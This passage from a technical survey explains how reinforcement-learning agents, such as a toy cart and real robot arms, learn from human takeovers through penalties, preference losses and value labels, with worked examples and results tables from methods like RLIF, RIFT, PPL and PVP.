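Unlike verdicts, penalties also add up. An action that leads to one takeover is penalized less than an action that leads to two, so the agent can choose between imperfect options where a bound would reject both.

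### The cart after one takeover

Suppose the cart has learned nothing yet, so all its values are 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. At the corner, it goes straight and the supervisor takes over. The new value of going straight is 0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0 − 0) = −0.5. The supervisor's hard left also enters the data with a reward of 0, so its value stays at 0.

| Action | Value to the supervisor | Learned value before | Learned value after |
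|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle left | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard left | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Braking | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Braking, the worst action, now looks as good as gentle left, the best. If the cart breaks ties at random, it has a one in three chance of braking next time. If it does, the supervisor will take over again and braking will also fall to −0.5. From then on the cart will turn left and the takeovers will stop. Without takeovers the cart stops learning, so it never finds out that a gentle left is better than a hard one.

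The example stores each value separately. But a neural network gives similar actions similar values, so a penalty for going straight may also lower the value of a gentle left turn.

### Earlier penalty methods

*Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes two forerunners. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), people watched an agent learn to play Atari games and blocked its catastrophic actions. The agent received a penalty for the situations in which they stepped in. A year later, *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning* applied a similar penalty to a drone.

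Wu and colleagues also penalise takeovers, but they separately train the driving policy to imitate the human's correction. Since a few human steps can get lost among thousands of the agent's own, their method replays a human step more often the more its estimated value exceeds that of the agent's action. They report that learning became over seven times more efficient on their driving task, but they credit the replay scheme, so the gain is not evidence for the penalty.

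All of these methods used the penalty alongside other signals. RLIF tests whether an agent can manage without a task reward.

### RLIF

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) base *RLIF* (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) on the observation that spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision, which is a poor correction to copy.

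RLIF follows the same routine as HG-DAgger but trains the agent differently. It gives the last step before each takeover a reward of −1 and all other steps a reward of 0. It stores all the data, including the corrections, and trains on it with an existing reinforcement learning algorithm called RLPD. RLPD is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions that the agent's current policy did not choose.

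The agent therefore uses the corrections as experience. It learns from them where a hard left leads and whether another takeover follows, but it isn't trained to imitate them. A clumsy correction does less damage than it would in HG-DAgger, because the agent can discover a better action that also avoids takeovers.

In exchange, RLIF needs the timing of takeovers to be informative. Luo and colleagues assume that a supervisor usually takes over when the agent's action is worse than the supervisor's own by more than some margin δ. They then bound how far the learned policy falls short of the best one:

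$$V^* - V^{\text{RLIF}} \le \min\left\{V^*-V^{\text{ref}},\ V^*-V^{\text{exp}}\right\} + \frac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

*V* is a policy's expected total reward under the true, unknown task reward. *V*<sup>*</sup> is this value for the best policy, *V*<sup>exp</sup> for the policy the supervisor follows when in control, and *V*<sup>ref</sup> for the policy the supervisor has in mind when judging the agent. The term ε measures how often the learned policy departs from the supervisor's two policies. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only *V*<sup>*</sup> − *V*<sup>exp</sup>.

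Suppose the best policy earns 10, and a supervisor with good judgement but poor control has a reference policy that earns 9.5 but earns only 6 when taking over. If δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, the last term is 0.5. RLIF's shortfall is then at most 1.0, and DAgger's is at most 4.5. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger under these assumptions. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a smaller bound on the shortfall doesn't guarantee a smaller shortfall, and the two bounds define ε differently.

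### RLIF in simulation and on a robot arm

As a first check, Luo and colleagues used a 36-square grid, which is small enough to compute all values exactly. The agent learned the right route from takeovers alone. Its values differed from the true task values, as expected, because they forecast takeovers.

The main tests used a simulated robot hand that rotates a pen and two simulated robots that walk or hop. Programs acted as the supervisor at three skill levels. The scores below are averages over those levels, and a score of 100 matches a reference expert. The column for DAgger variants gives the best average among two versions each of DAgger and HG-DAgger.

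| Task | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | Best DAgger variant | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 78 | 35 | 54 | 54 |
| Walker | 104 | 67 | 67 | 44 |
| Hopper | 109 | 91 | 51 | 65 |

RLIF's averages are 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 times those of the best DAgger variant, and only the last is within the range of two to three times claimed in the paper's introduction. The advantage was largest with poor supervisors. On the hopper, with a supervisor who scored about 15, RLIF reached 108 and HG-DAgger reached 25. On the walker, with the most skilled supervisor, an HG-DAgger variant scored slightly higher than RLIF, 113 to 109.

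RLIF scored 91 on the hopper even with random takeovers, which give no information about the agent's actions. Some of its success must therefore come from another source, likely the data it starts with, which includes 10 to 50 expert runs in each simulated task, with every reward set to 0. Only the agent's own steps can receive a reward of −1, so the learned values are higher for whatever resembles the expert runs and the corrections, which amounts to a mild form of imitation.

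The best evidence that timing matters is an experiment on the walker that varied the supervisor's judgement and skill separately.

| Supervisor's judgement | Poor corrections | Good corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | 34 | 79 |
| Good | 103 | 109 |

The agent learned more from a supervisor who knew when to take over but steered badly than from one who steered well but took over at the wrong times. The score of 79 varied widely between repetitions, with a reported spread of 50, but the drop from 103 to 34 in the left column is hard to attribute to chance. RLIF can tolerate poor corrections as long as the supervisor knows when to make them.

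The learning algorithm matters too. Another algorithm, implicit Q-learning, averaged only 43, 38 and 27 on the three tasks when the same kind of rule timed the takeovers.

Luo and colleagues also tried RLIF with a human operator and a real robot arm with wrist cameras. The operator took over by touching a 3D mouse. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm. It succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds of training, about 20 minutes in total. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds. These results show that a person can time takeovers well enough for RLIF to work. However, they cover only two short tasks, with runs of at most five seconds, and the operator applied a demanding standard that left little undecided, stepping in whenever the arm seemed to be doing poorly.

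### A penalty that fades: Res-HIL

RLIF puts the whole penalty on one step and relies on value learning to spread it. That can take many runs, and on a physical robot every run costs time. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, penalise several steps directly, with less blame for earlier ones:

$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - \lambda\rho^i, \quad i = 0,\dots,I-1$$

Here *t* is the agent's last step before the takeover and *r* is the task reward. In the experiments, λ was 0.05, ρ was 0.6 and *I* was 3, so the last three steps lost 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018. This brings back a window like EIL's, but getting its length wrong matters less, because a step inside the window that didn't contribute to the takeover loses only a little reward, which later evidence can outweigh. A step outside the window that did contribute can still lose value through learning.

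Res-HIL starts from a policy trained on 20 demonstrations and leaves it unchanged. A second policy learns small adjustments to add to the first policy's actions. Res-HIL penalizes the steps before a takeover and, like HG-DAgger, uses the human's correction as an example to imitate, in this case for the second policy. The robot also receives a reward of 10 for completing the task and −2 for failing.

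Iavorskaia and colleagues tested it on a real robot arm in five tasks that involved inserting pegs, fitting a lid and routing a cable. They compared it with HIL-SERL, an established method that trains the whole policy with human takeovers. These are the percentages of successful trials.

| Task | Starting policy | Res-HIL after 10 minutes | HIL-SERL after 10 minutes | Res-HIL at the end | HIL-SERL at the end |
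|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, easy | 36 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Peg, hard | 28 | 64 | 30 | 96 | 94 |
| Lid | 44 | 50 | 10 | 100 | 84 |
| Cable, two cameras | 46 | 66 | 0 | 88 | 0 |
| Cable, three cameras | 70 | 92 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The comparison covers whole systems, so it provides little evidence about the penalty itself. Iavorskaia and colleagues tested the parts separately by removing one at a time on the easy peg task. The full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it had reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. Without imitation of the corrections, it reached only 20%. On this task, the penalty sped up learning, but the method needed imitation to succeed reliably. RLIF learns without imitation, but it used a different algorithm on different tasks, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

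### What avoidance leaves undecided

Once the cart turns left at every corner, its takeovers stop and the penalty has nothing more to teach. Pronovost and colleagues generalise this observation. Every policy visits each combination of state and action with a certain frequency *d*(*s*, *a*). If φ(*s*, *a*) is the probability of a takeover in each, the policy's overall takeover rate is an average:

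$$\mathcal{I}(d) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\left[\phi(s,a)\right]$$

The possible frequencies form a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. Because the takeover rate is a weighted average of these frequencies, the policies with the lowest rate make up one face of the solid, which can be anything from a single corner to a large flat side. If the supervisor took over at every departure from the best action, only the best policy would have the lowest rate. If the supervisor objected to just one action in one state, almost every policy that avoids that action there would have the lowest rate.

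All policies on the face have the same takeover rate, so the penalty cannot rank them. RLIF's learning algorithm adds a small bonus for varied behaviour, to encourage exploration, and this bonus determines which of these policies the agent learns. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if some policy avoids all takeovers and the bonus is very small, the agent acts as randomly as it can without triggering a takeover, as if it had no task.

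How much value the cart loses this way depends on the supervisor. If the cart picks at random between a gentle and a hard left, the average value of its action is 0.9, close to the best possible 1.0. With a more tolerant supervisor, whose threshold is 0.85, going straight also becomes acceptable because its gap is 0.8, and the average over the three remaining actions drops to 0.67. The cart then still drives straight on at a third of corners, even after learning everything it can from this supervisor's takeovers.

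The clearest demonstration uses a simulated lunar lander. A program stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground, which avoided the penalty completely. In another environment, a two-legged running robot called Half Cheetah bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

Pronovost and colleagues call this agent RLIF, but it is their own version, which learned from emergency stops. The original also had corrections to learn from, and its supervisors objected to far more. The lander result therefore shows what a penalty alone can fail to teach, and doesn't cast doubt on the peg and cloth results.

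### Staying close to a prior policy

An agent under supervision usually has some training already, and Pronovost and colleagues use that training to choose among the policies that avoid takeovers. Their method, RIFT (residual intervention fine-tuning), looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\right]$$

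The prior policy π<sub>0</sub> is the agent's policy before the takeovers, for example one learned by behavioural cloning. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much the new policy's choice probabilities differ from the prior's and is 0 when they are identical. When the weight ω is small, avoiding takeovers takes priority, and resemblance to the prior decides between policies that avoid them about equally well.

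Suppose the cart's prior policy goes straight 50% of the time, turns gently left 30%, and turns hard left or brakes 10% each. Under the original supervisor, takeovers rule out going straight and braking. If only this one choice matters, RIFT keeps the two left turns in their old proportion of three to one, and the average value is 0.95, compared with 0.9 for the agent that has only the penalty. Under the tolerant supervisor, going straight remains an option, and the prior policy makes it the most likely one, so the average is 0.53. This is better than the prior policy's 0.49 but worse than the 0.67 from random choice. RIFT works well when the prior policy gives more probability to the better actions among those the supervisor allows.

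Pronovost and colleagues prove that if more than one pattern of behaviour avoids takeovers, no way of choosing between them is right for every task reward. They also trained a prior policy on the takeover penalty alone, so that it would add no information beyond the penalty. It succeeded in almost half its attempts, and RIFT hardly changed that rate.

In simulation, with more useful priors, RIFT outperformed the penalty-only agent on the lander, Half Cheetah and a two-legged walker, most clearly when supervisors rarely objected. In one set of lander tests, RIFT succeeded 99% of the time and the penalty-only agent 62%. When the stops came 32 steps late, RIFT still succeeded 99% of the time and the penalty-only agent 1%. RIFT also performed well when takeovers were noisy. The weight ω does not need careful tuning, since values within a factor of ten or more of the best one gave similar results.

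Programs issued all the stops in these experiments. Pronovost and colleagues chose this to control how informative the supervisor was, and they name the lack of human subjects as a limitation. How much an agent would gain from RIFT depends on how much of a task real supervisors leave undecided, and nobody yet knows how much that is.

### When avoidance is guaranteed

An agent that also earns a task reward might not learn to avoid takeovers, because it might accept one in return for more task reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) settles this question for a case where an automatic rule intervenes. The rule gives control to a backup policy when the estimated danger of the agent's action exceeds that of the backup policy by more than a fixed margin. For training purposes, the run ends there with a negative reward.

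They show that every optimal policy in this training problem triggers the rule with probability zero, however small the penalty. The result requires the rule to leave at least one action unblocked in every state. Task rewards in this setting are never negative, so continuing with unblocked actions earns at least 0, which is better than taking a penalty and receiving no further reward.

The guarantee fails if some state has no unblocked action. Suppose the cart earns 5 for reaching the corner quickly and 2 for reaching it slowly, and every action there is blocked if the cart arrives fast. With a penalty of 1, speeding earns 4 in total, compared with 2 for going slowly, so the best policy is to speed despite the intervention. A penalty of 10 would prevent this, but for any penalty, some tasks offer enough reward to outweigh it.

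The rule meets the condition because it measures danger relative to the backup policy, and the safest action in a state is never more dangerous than the backup's choice. A human who applied a takeover threshold exactly would also meet it, since the best action in any state has a value gap of 0. But people plausibly also take over because the whole situation looks dangerous, which leaves the agent no acceptable action. The proof also assumes a fixed rule and an agent that finds an optimal policy, so it describes an ideal case for human supervisors.

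### The price of a takeover

The size of the takeover penalty, which critics can call arbitrary, matters mainly when there is also a task reward. If the penalty is the only reward, the policy with the fewest takeovers is the same at −1 as at −10, although the bonus for varied behaviour can make takeovers more frequent if it is too large. Now suppose there is a task reward, and a shortcut earns the cart an extra 0.3 but leads to a takeover half the time. At a penalty of 0.5 the shortcut gains 0.05 on average, and at a penalty of 1 it loses 0.2. Whether the cart learns to take the shortcut therefore depends on the penalty the designer chose, even though the supervisor takes over in the same places.

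Iavorskaia and colleagues set this number by hand, aiming for a penalty large enough to discourage takeovers but too small to outweigh the reward for success. Each takeover subtracts a total of 0.098 from the robot's reward, and only the first two in a run count, so the penalties never exceed about 2% of the reward for success. A side effect of this cap is that a run that is going badly incurs no further penalty from the third takeover on.

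Wagener and colleagues give a partial basis for choosing the size of the penalty. If their condition holds and the agent learns perfectly, any negative reward works. For an agent that falls short of the optimum by ε, they show that removing the rule after training raises the discounted probability of an unsafe outcome by at most ε divided by the size of the penalty. With ε = 0.05, the increase is at most 0.05 for a penalty of 1 and 0.5 for a penalty of 0.1. A larger penalty therefore protects more against imperfect learning, but it weakens their guarantee on task performance if the best policy would sometimes have triggered the rule.

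If a takeover ends the run, the agent also loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards, a hidden penalty that may be far larger than the explicit one. Pronovost and colleagues demonstrated this by setting the explicit penalty to zero while still counting each stop as the end of the task. The agent avoided stops anyway, ignored its prior policy, and its success rate collapsed. They recommend treating a stopped run as cut off rather than finished, so that the reward the agent could have earned from there still counts.

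### Feedback that changes with the agent

A deeper objection is that human feedback may not work like a reward. In reinforcement learning, the reward for an action in a given state doesn't depend on how the agent behaves elsewhere. But *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) reports that whether people gave positive or negative feedback for a decision depended on the learner's current policy. For example, people may praise a clumsy turn from a beginner and criticise the same turn from an agent that usually does better.

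If takeovers follow the same pattern, the stored rewards will conflict. Suppose the supervisor allows a wide turn 30 times early in training, then takes over 10 times for the same turn later, when the cart can do better. An agent that trains on all the data sees an average reward of −0.25, which matches neither the old standard nor the new one. Discarding old data would help, but collecting human takeovers takes a lot of effort, and methods such as RLIF and RIFT need fewer of them because they reuse old ones.

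Takeovers can also depend on the policy in a second way. In the model of Poletti and colleagues, a supervisor stops the agent because of what it is likely to do next. The supervisor may take over the cart early because they expect it to go straight at the corner. Once the cart has learned to turn, the same approach to the corner is harmless, but the old penalties still count against that approach.

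One reply is that the objection depends on how the supervisor judges. If the supervisor compares each action with the best available one, and expects sensible driving afterwards, the standard doesn't change as the agent improves, and takeovers become rarer because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Luo and colleagues observed this decline on the pen task, but the supervisor was a program with a fixed standard, so the result doesn't show that people judge this way.

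MacGlashan and colleagues responded differently, by changing the learning method. Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as a judgement of how much better or worse an action is than the agent's current behaviour, and adjusts the policy directly. This suits a trainer who gives both praise and criticism, but a takeover gives only criticism, so an agent that learned from it this way would still have to find out what to do instead. Their evidence also comes from people who were deliberately giving feedback, whereas a supervisor may take over at the same point regardless of how well the cart usually drives.

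## The takeover as a preference for the human's action

After one penalty for going straight, the cart was as likely to brake as to turn gently left. The correction gives some evidence of what to do instead. Under the implied preference, the supervisor judged the human action *a*⁺ to be better than the action *a*⁻ that the agent was about to take in the same state:

$$Q(s,a^+) > Q(s,a^-)$$

At the corner, reading the takeover as a preference means that hard left was better than straight. This claim is modest in some ways. It doesn't imply that going straight was unacceptable or that hard left was the best action available, and it doesn't require interpreting the times when the human did not take over.

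### What the supervisor must have known and done

The inference needs three premises, and one is that the supervisor knew what the agent was about to do. A person standing beside the cart can see its position and speed but not its next command. Suppose the cart was about to turn gently left when the supervisor took the controls and steered hard left. The log would then give the pair "hard left over gentle left", which reverses the supervisor's real ranking.

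A takeover shows a preference for the human's action only if the supervisor judged that action to be better than the agent's. An operator who takes over from a cup-washing robot just to finish the wash may have had no objection to the movement the robot was about to make.

Finally, reading a takeover as a preference requires that the supervisor carried out the action they intended. If they mean to turn gently left but panic and brake, the takeover is recorded as a preference for braking over going straight, even though they value braking at 0.1 and going straight at 0.2. RLIF tolerates clumsy corrections because it doesn't rely on their being good, whereas a method that learns from preferences relies on their being at least better than what the agent would have done.

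### The preference loss

A common way to train a policy on such pairs is the logistic preference loss:

$$\ell_{\text{pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a^+\mid s) - \beta\log\pi(a^-\mid s)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β is a scale factor. The loss is small when the policy is much more likely to choose the human's action than the agent's. With β = 1 it simplifies to

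$$\ell_{\text{pref}} = -\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi(a^+\mid s)+\pi(a^-\mid s)}$$

Suppose the cart's policy goes straight with probability 0.7 and chooses each of the other three actions with probability 0.1. The supervisor takes over and steers hard left. The fraction is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so the loss is about 2.08. If training swapped the probabilities of going straight and steering hard left, the fraction would be 0.875 and the loss about 0.13.

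A policy network typically gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. One training step on this pair, with a learning rate of 1, raises the score of hard left by 0.875 and lowers the score of straight by the same amount.

| Action | Value to the supervisor | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle left | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.137 |
| Hard left | 0.8 | 0.100 | 0.328 |
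| Straight | 0.2 | 0.700 | 0.399 |
| Braking | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.137 |

The probabilities of gentle left and braking rise equally, although one is the best action and the other the worst. The pair contains no information about either action, so their scores haven't changed. Their probabilities rise only because all the probabilities must add up to 1, and going straight lost more than hard left gained.

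This is an advantage over EIL's correction loss, which wrongly ranked hard left above gentle left. Imitation has a similar flaw, since a policy that copied the correction perfectly would never turn gently left.

A preference cannot train an agent by itself, because something else has to keep the policy on sensible actions. A cart that brakes 90% of the time, steers hard left 8.75% and goes straight 1.25% has the same loss of 0.13 as one that steers hard left 70% of the time and goes straight 10%, because both are seven times as likely to steer hard left as to go straight.

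The loss does work well for the cart that arrived at the corner too fast and chose gentle left, the least bad action, only for the supervisor to take over anyway. If the supervisor also steers gently left, the two terms cancel and training changes nothing, whereas EIL's bound loss would have penalized gentle left.

### Predictive Preference Learning

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) addresses the first premise by showing the supervisor where the agent is heading. Its method, PPL, works in rounds of ten steps, or one second in the driving task. At the start of each round, the agent selects an action, and a model predicts where the agent would be after each of the next ten steps if it kept repeating that action. The supervisor sees these positions as a line of dots on the screen and takes over for the next ten steps if the path looks unsafe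 or undesirable.

During a takeover, PPL stores every human action as an example to imitate. At each step the agent also selects an action, which the machine doesn't execute, and PPL pairs the human's action *a*⁺ with the agent's action *a*⁻. It then predicts the next *L* states the agent would reach by repeating *a*⁻, and stores the pair (*a*⁺, *a*⁻) for the current state and each predicted state. In the driving task *L* was 4, so a takeover of ten steps produces 10 examples to imitate and 50 preference pairs.

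The policy trains on both kinds of data:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(a^+\mid s) - \beta\log\pi(a^-\mid s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{h}}}\big[\log\pi(a^+\mid s)\big]$$

The second term is ordinary imitation. Cai and colleagues set β to 0.1, and at that value the preference term keeps pushing the two probabilities apart with almost constant force, even after the human's action has become much more likely than the agent's. The imitation term is therefore needed to restrain the policy.

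The display only partly meets the first premise. The forecast refreshes once per round, but the agent selects a new action at every step of the takeover. PPL treats each of these actions as one the supervisor rejected, even though the supervisor never saw them. Suppose the cart's supervisor steers hard left for three steps, and the agent selects gentle left in the second step. PPL then stores "hard left over gentle left" as the supervisor's preference.

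### How well PPL performed

Cai and colleagues had five students supervise a simulated car in heavy traffic. Each method trained for 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes with PPL. The table gives the share of test drives in which the car reached its destination without help. PVP (Proxy Value Propagation) is an earlier method from the same laboratory that assigns opposite values to the human's action and the agent's.

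| Method | Successful drives | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 76% | 2,900 |
| PVP | 46% | 4,900 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 45% | 3,200 |
| Mandlekar and colleagues | 23% | 5,200 |
| EIL | 1% | 6,900 |

The human experts succeeded in 95% of their own drives.

In further tests, a trained neural network acted as the supervisor. It took over whenever the forecast contained a crash or a departure from the road, or when the car was too slow. All the methods used this rule, so any difference between them must come from how they learned, not from the display. PPL reached 80% after 6,000 steps, close to the network's own 83%, while PVP reached 56% after 10,000. On a simulated robot arm that wiped a table, PPL reached 80% with 200 steps from the supervisor, and PVP reached 58% with 2,300. The gap was smaller when the arm had to fit a metal ring over a peg. PPL reached 51% and PVP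 35%, with almost the same amount of supervision.

Cai and colleagues also removed or altered parts of PPL, again with the network as supervisor.

| Version | Successful drives |
|---|---|
| Full PPL | 81% |
| Imitation loss only | 42% |
| Preference loss only | 4% |
| Human's action imitated in the stored pairs, agent's action ignored | 36% |
| Random action in place of the human's | 45% |
| Random action in place of the agent's | 38% |

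The preference loss almost doubled the success rate when the policy also imitated the corrections, but was nearly useless without that imitation, as the braking cart example would suggest. The fourth row is the best evidence for using the comparison, because copying the human's action into the predicted states did not help, while ranking it above the agent's action there helped a lot. Apparently, hard left is not always the right action in those states, but it is usually better than going straight.

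The gain also depends on the loss used to learn from the pairs. With two other preference losses, IPO and SLiC-HF, the same method reached only 35% and 32%, which is worse than using no preferences. A third, DPO, did as well as the original loss but needs an already trained policy as a reference.

### Preferences in states the agent never reached

PPL copies each pair to predicted states, so it also assumes that the supervisor would still prefer the same action a few steps later. The reason for accepting this risk is that supervisors who can see the forecast take over early, so the agent never reaches the dangerous states during training. Corrections made in safe states teach it little about how to act in dangerous ones.

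Suppose the cart has to leave the corridor by a passage on the left but goes straight, and the supervisor steers hard left. PPL would store "hard left over straight" for the predicted states one and four steps later. Hard left is still better after one step, but after four the predicted cart has passed the opening. A hard left would then drive it into the wall, while going straight would only take it along the wrong route.

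Cai and colleagues describe the trade-off with a bound on how far the agent's policy falls short of the human's. For small β,

$$J(\pi_{\text{h}}) - J(\pi_{\text{a}}) = O\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon+\delta_{\text{pref}}}+\delta_{\text{dist}}\right)$$

*J* is a policy's expected total reward, and ε measures how far the agent falls short of minimising the preference loss. δ<sub>dist</sub> is the mismatch between the states in the preference data and the states the agent visits. A longer horizon *L* reduces this mismatch by adding states the agent is likely to enter. But it also increases δ<sub>pref</sub>, the mismatch between the stored pairs and the pairs that would have arisen if the human and the agent had both chosen their actions in the predicted state.

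This second term is stricter than a preference requires, because it counts an error whenever the human would have acted differently in the predicted state, even if the stored action is still better than the agent's. The bound may therefore be too pessimistic about long horizons. It is also lenient in one respect, because it measures the agent against the human and so doesn't account for cases where the human acts badly.

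The experiments are consistent with the trade-off. In the driving task, success rose as *L* went from 2 to 4, then levelled off and fell. With *L* between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000. Moderate errors in the predicted states mattered less. When Cai and colleagues added random noise of up to a quarter of the predicted state's size, PPL still did better than the other methods in driving and table wiping. A crude forecast in which all other traffic stood still lowered success by only three percentage points.

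All these experiments took place in simulation, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they assume an expert who always knows the best correction and performs it accurately.

### Opposite values for the two actions

Another way to use the pair is to give each action a value of its own. Proxy Value Propagation, which dates from 2023, does this. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, set the value of the human's action to +1 and the value of the agent's to −1, and penalise departures from these targets:

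$$\ell_{\text{PV}} = \big(Q(s,a^+)-1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a^-)+1\big)^2$$

Multiplying out the squares shows how this relates to a preference:

$$\ell_{\text{PV}} = 2\big(Q(s,a^-)-Q(s,a^+)\big) + Q(s,a^+)^2 + Q(s,a^-)^2 + 2$$

The first term compares the two actions, since it only rewards a gap between them. The squares stop that gap from growing without limit. When Peng and colleagues left them out, the success rate in one driving simulator dropped from 73% to 27%.

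Q-learning, with every reward set to 0, spreads the labels to other states. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and steering hard left at the corner has a value of 1, the step that brings the cart to the corner has a value of 0.9. Under the takeover penalty, the value of that step would stay at 0.

The difference matters when the earlier step was the mistake. Suppose the cart speeds towards the corner, and the supervisor takes over and steers gently left. If no other step lowers the values, PVP gives gentle left a value of 1 and speeding a value of 0.9, whereas the takeover penalty eventually gave speeding −0.9. PVP in effect assumes that the agent will make the correction itself next time and that this will be enough. That is reasonable if the agent only lacked the right action at the corner, but not if it arrived too fast.

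On balance, the propagation helped. In a driving simulator with human supervisors, PVP's car completed 86% of its test drives after 40,000 training steps, 14,600 of them under human control. Without propagation, it completed 22%. The method of Mandlekar and colleagues reached 47% with 35,800 human steps, and HG-DAgger reached 5% with 39,000. These figures come from the best version of each policy saved during training, which inflates all of them, and the researchers could repeat the tests with human supervisors only a few times.

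A simpler design would give the human's action a reward of +1 and the agent's a reward of −1. According to Peng and colleagues, this fails because the agent's blocked action never happened, so there is no next state from which to estimate its value and the −1 cannot be used. That leaves only the +1, which the agent can collect by behaving badly until the human takes over. In a preliminary experiment, an agent trained this way learned nothing. RLIF avoids the problem by penalising the last step the agent executed.

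### Value labels on a real delivery robot

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) adapts PVP for physical robots by adding an imitation loss on the corrections. It states three assumptions: human actions are optimal, the actions that humans interrupt are undesirable, and the actions that humans let pass are compatible with what they want. Together, these assumptions are much stronger than a preference. The second and third give the acceptability bound, and the first again ranks hard left above gentle left.

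One of the robots, a four-wheeled delivery robot, had to travel down a corridor 2.5 metres wide using only camera and depth images. It learned from scratch in 2,000 steps, about seven minutes of supervision. The baseline was behavioural cloning on about 2,000 steps of human driving, and each test had 20 trials.

| Test | Value labels and imitation | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight | 100% | 25% |
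| Passing fixed obstacles | 85% | 50% |
| Passing a walking person | 90% | 45% |
| Stopping for someone who steps in front | 100% | 60% |

A second robot, with four legs, learned to follow a person. It succeeded in every trial, including on sharp turns that nobody had shown it. Behavioural cloning always failed on those turns.

These results show that the method can work outside simulation with very little human time. They don't show whether the opposite values are responsible. The method differs from behavioural cloning both in its value labels and in collecting data through takeovers, and the robot tests didn't include a method such as HG-DAgger, which collects data through takeovers but doesn't use value labels.

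### A positive label for every correction

Some recent systems keep only half of the preference. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. The policy is a large neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. A second network estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds. The method uses these estimates to calculate the *advantage* of each recorded action, or how much better things went than expected. The policy then trains on all the data, with each action marked "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise. In use, the robot receives the "positive" mark, so it produces the kind of action that had that mark in training.

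Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the second network estimates. Amin and colleagues found this useful and call it reasonable if one assumes that experts always give good corrections. The agent's actions before the takeover are still labeled by their estimated advantage, so they don't automatically get the negative label.

The exception changes a label only where the network rates a correction as poor. If the cart's supervisor panics and brakes, and the network correctly estimates that braking was a setback, the policy still learns braking as a positive example. Amin and colleagues note that taking over disrupts the task, that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality, and that corrections don't improve subtler aspects of performance such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot things it would not find by itself.

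The full training method more than doubled hourly completions on the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures. It combined corrections with a great deal of autonomous practice, so the gain is not evidence for the labelling rule. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) also applies the rule to humanoid shop robots, marking every correction as positive regardless of its estimated advantage.

### Preferences from before the takeover

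All the methods so far build their preferences from what the human did. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, Yale University, 2026) also builds them from when the human took over. If people take over after watching things get worse, the earlier states before a takeover can be treated as preferred to the later ones.

The data came from an earlier experiment in which 120 participants supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They could pause the arm and correct its path. Wang and Fitzgerald used the 876 corrections that came within the first 90% of the planned movement. Takeover records usually don't include what the agent would have done next, but this log included the rest of the plan.

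Wang and Fitzgerald compared two ways of building pairs from the correction. One treats the whole corrected path as better than the rest of the plan. The other divides both into 30 matching points and treats the corrected path as better at each point.

The researchers also had two hypotheses about how value changes before the takeover. In the first, value falls at every step until the person takes over. In the second, it rises to a peak and then falls, and the method has to estimate where the peak was. The researchers tried comparing only neighbouring steps, which gives 19 pairs for a run of 20 steps, and comparing all pairs of steps, which gives 190.

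A neural network then learned a value function *V* from the pairs. The model of choice is similar to the logistic one but uses the cumulative normal curve Φ:

$$P(x_a \succ x_b) = \Phi\left(\frac{V(x_a)-V(x_b)}{0.1}\right)$$

A state that is better by 0.1 wins the comparison 84% of the time. These comparisons are between states or whole paths, whereas the cart's pair compares two actions in the same state.

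Wang and Fitzgerald could not observe a person's true values, so they tested the learned ones indirectly. In *goal inference*, the method had to infer which of about 2,500 candidate positions the person wanted the object moved to. The score is the KL divergence between its answer and a target centred on the true position, where 0 is perfect. In *correction forecasting*, a second network predicted how many seconds remained until the takeover from the recent history of values. The results below come from the stage at which the researchers chose the settings, and the results use neighbouring steps for the two hypotheses about the time before the takeover.

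| Source of the pairs | Goal inference (divergence) | Forecasting (average error) |
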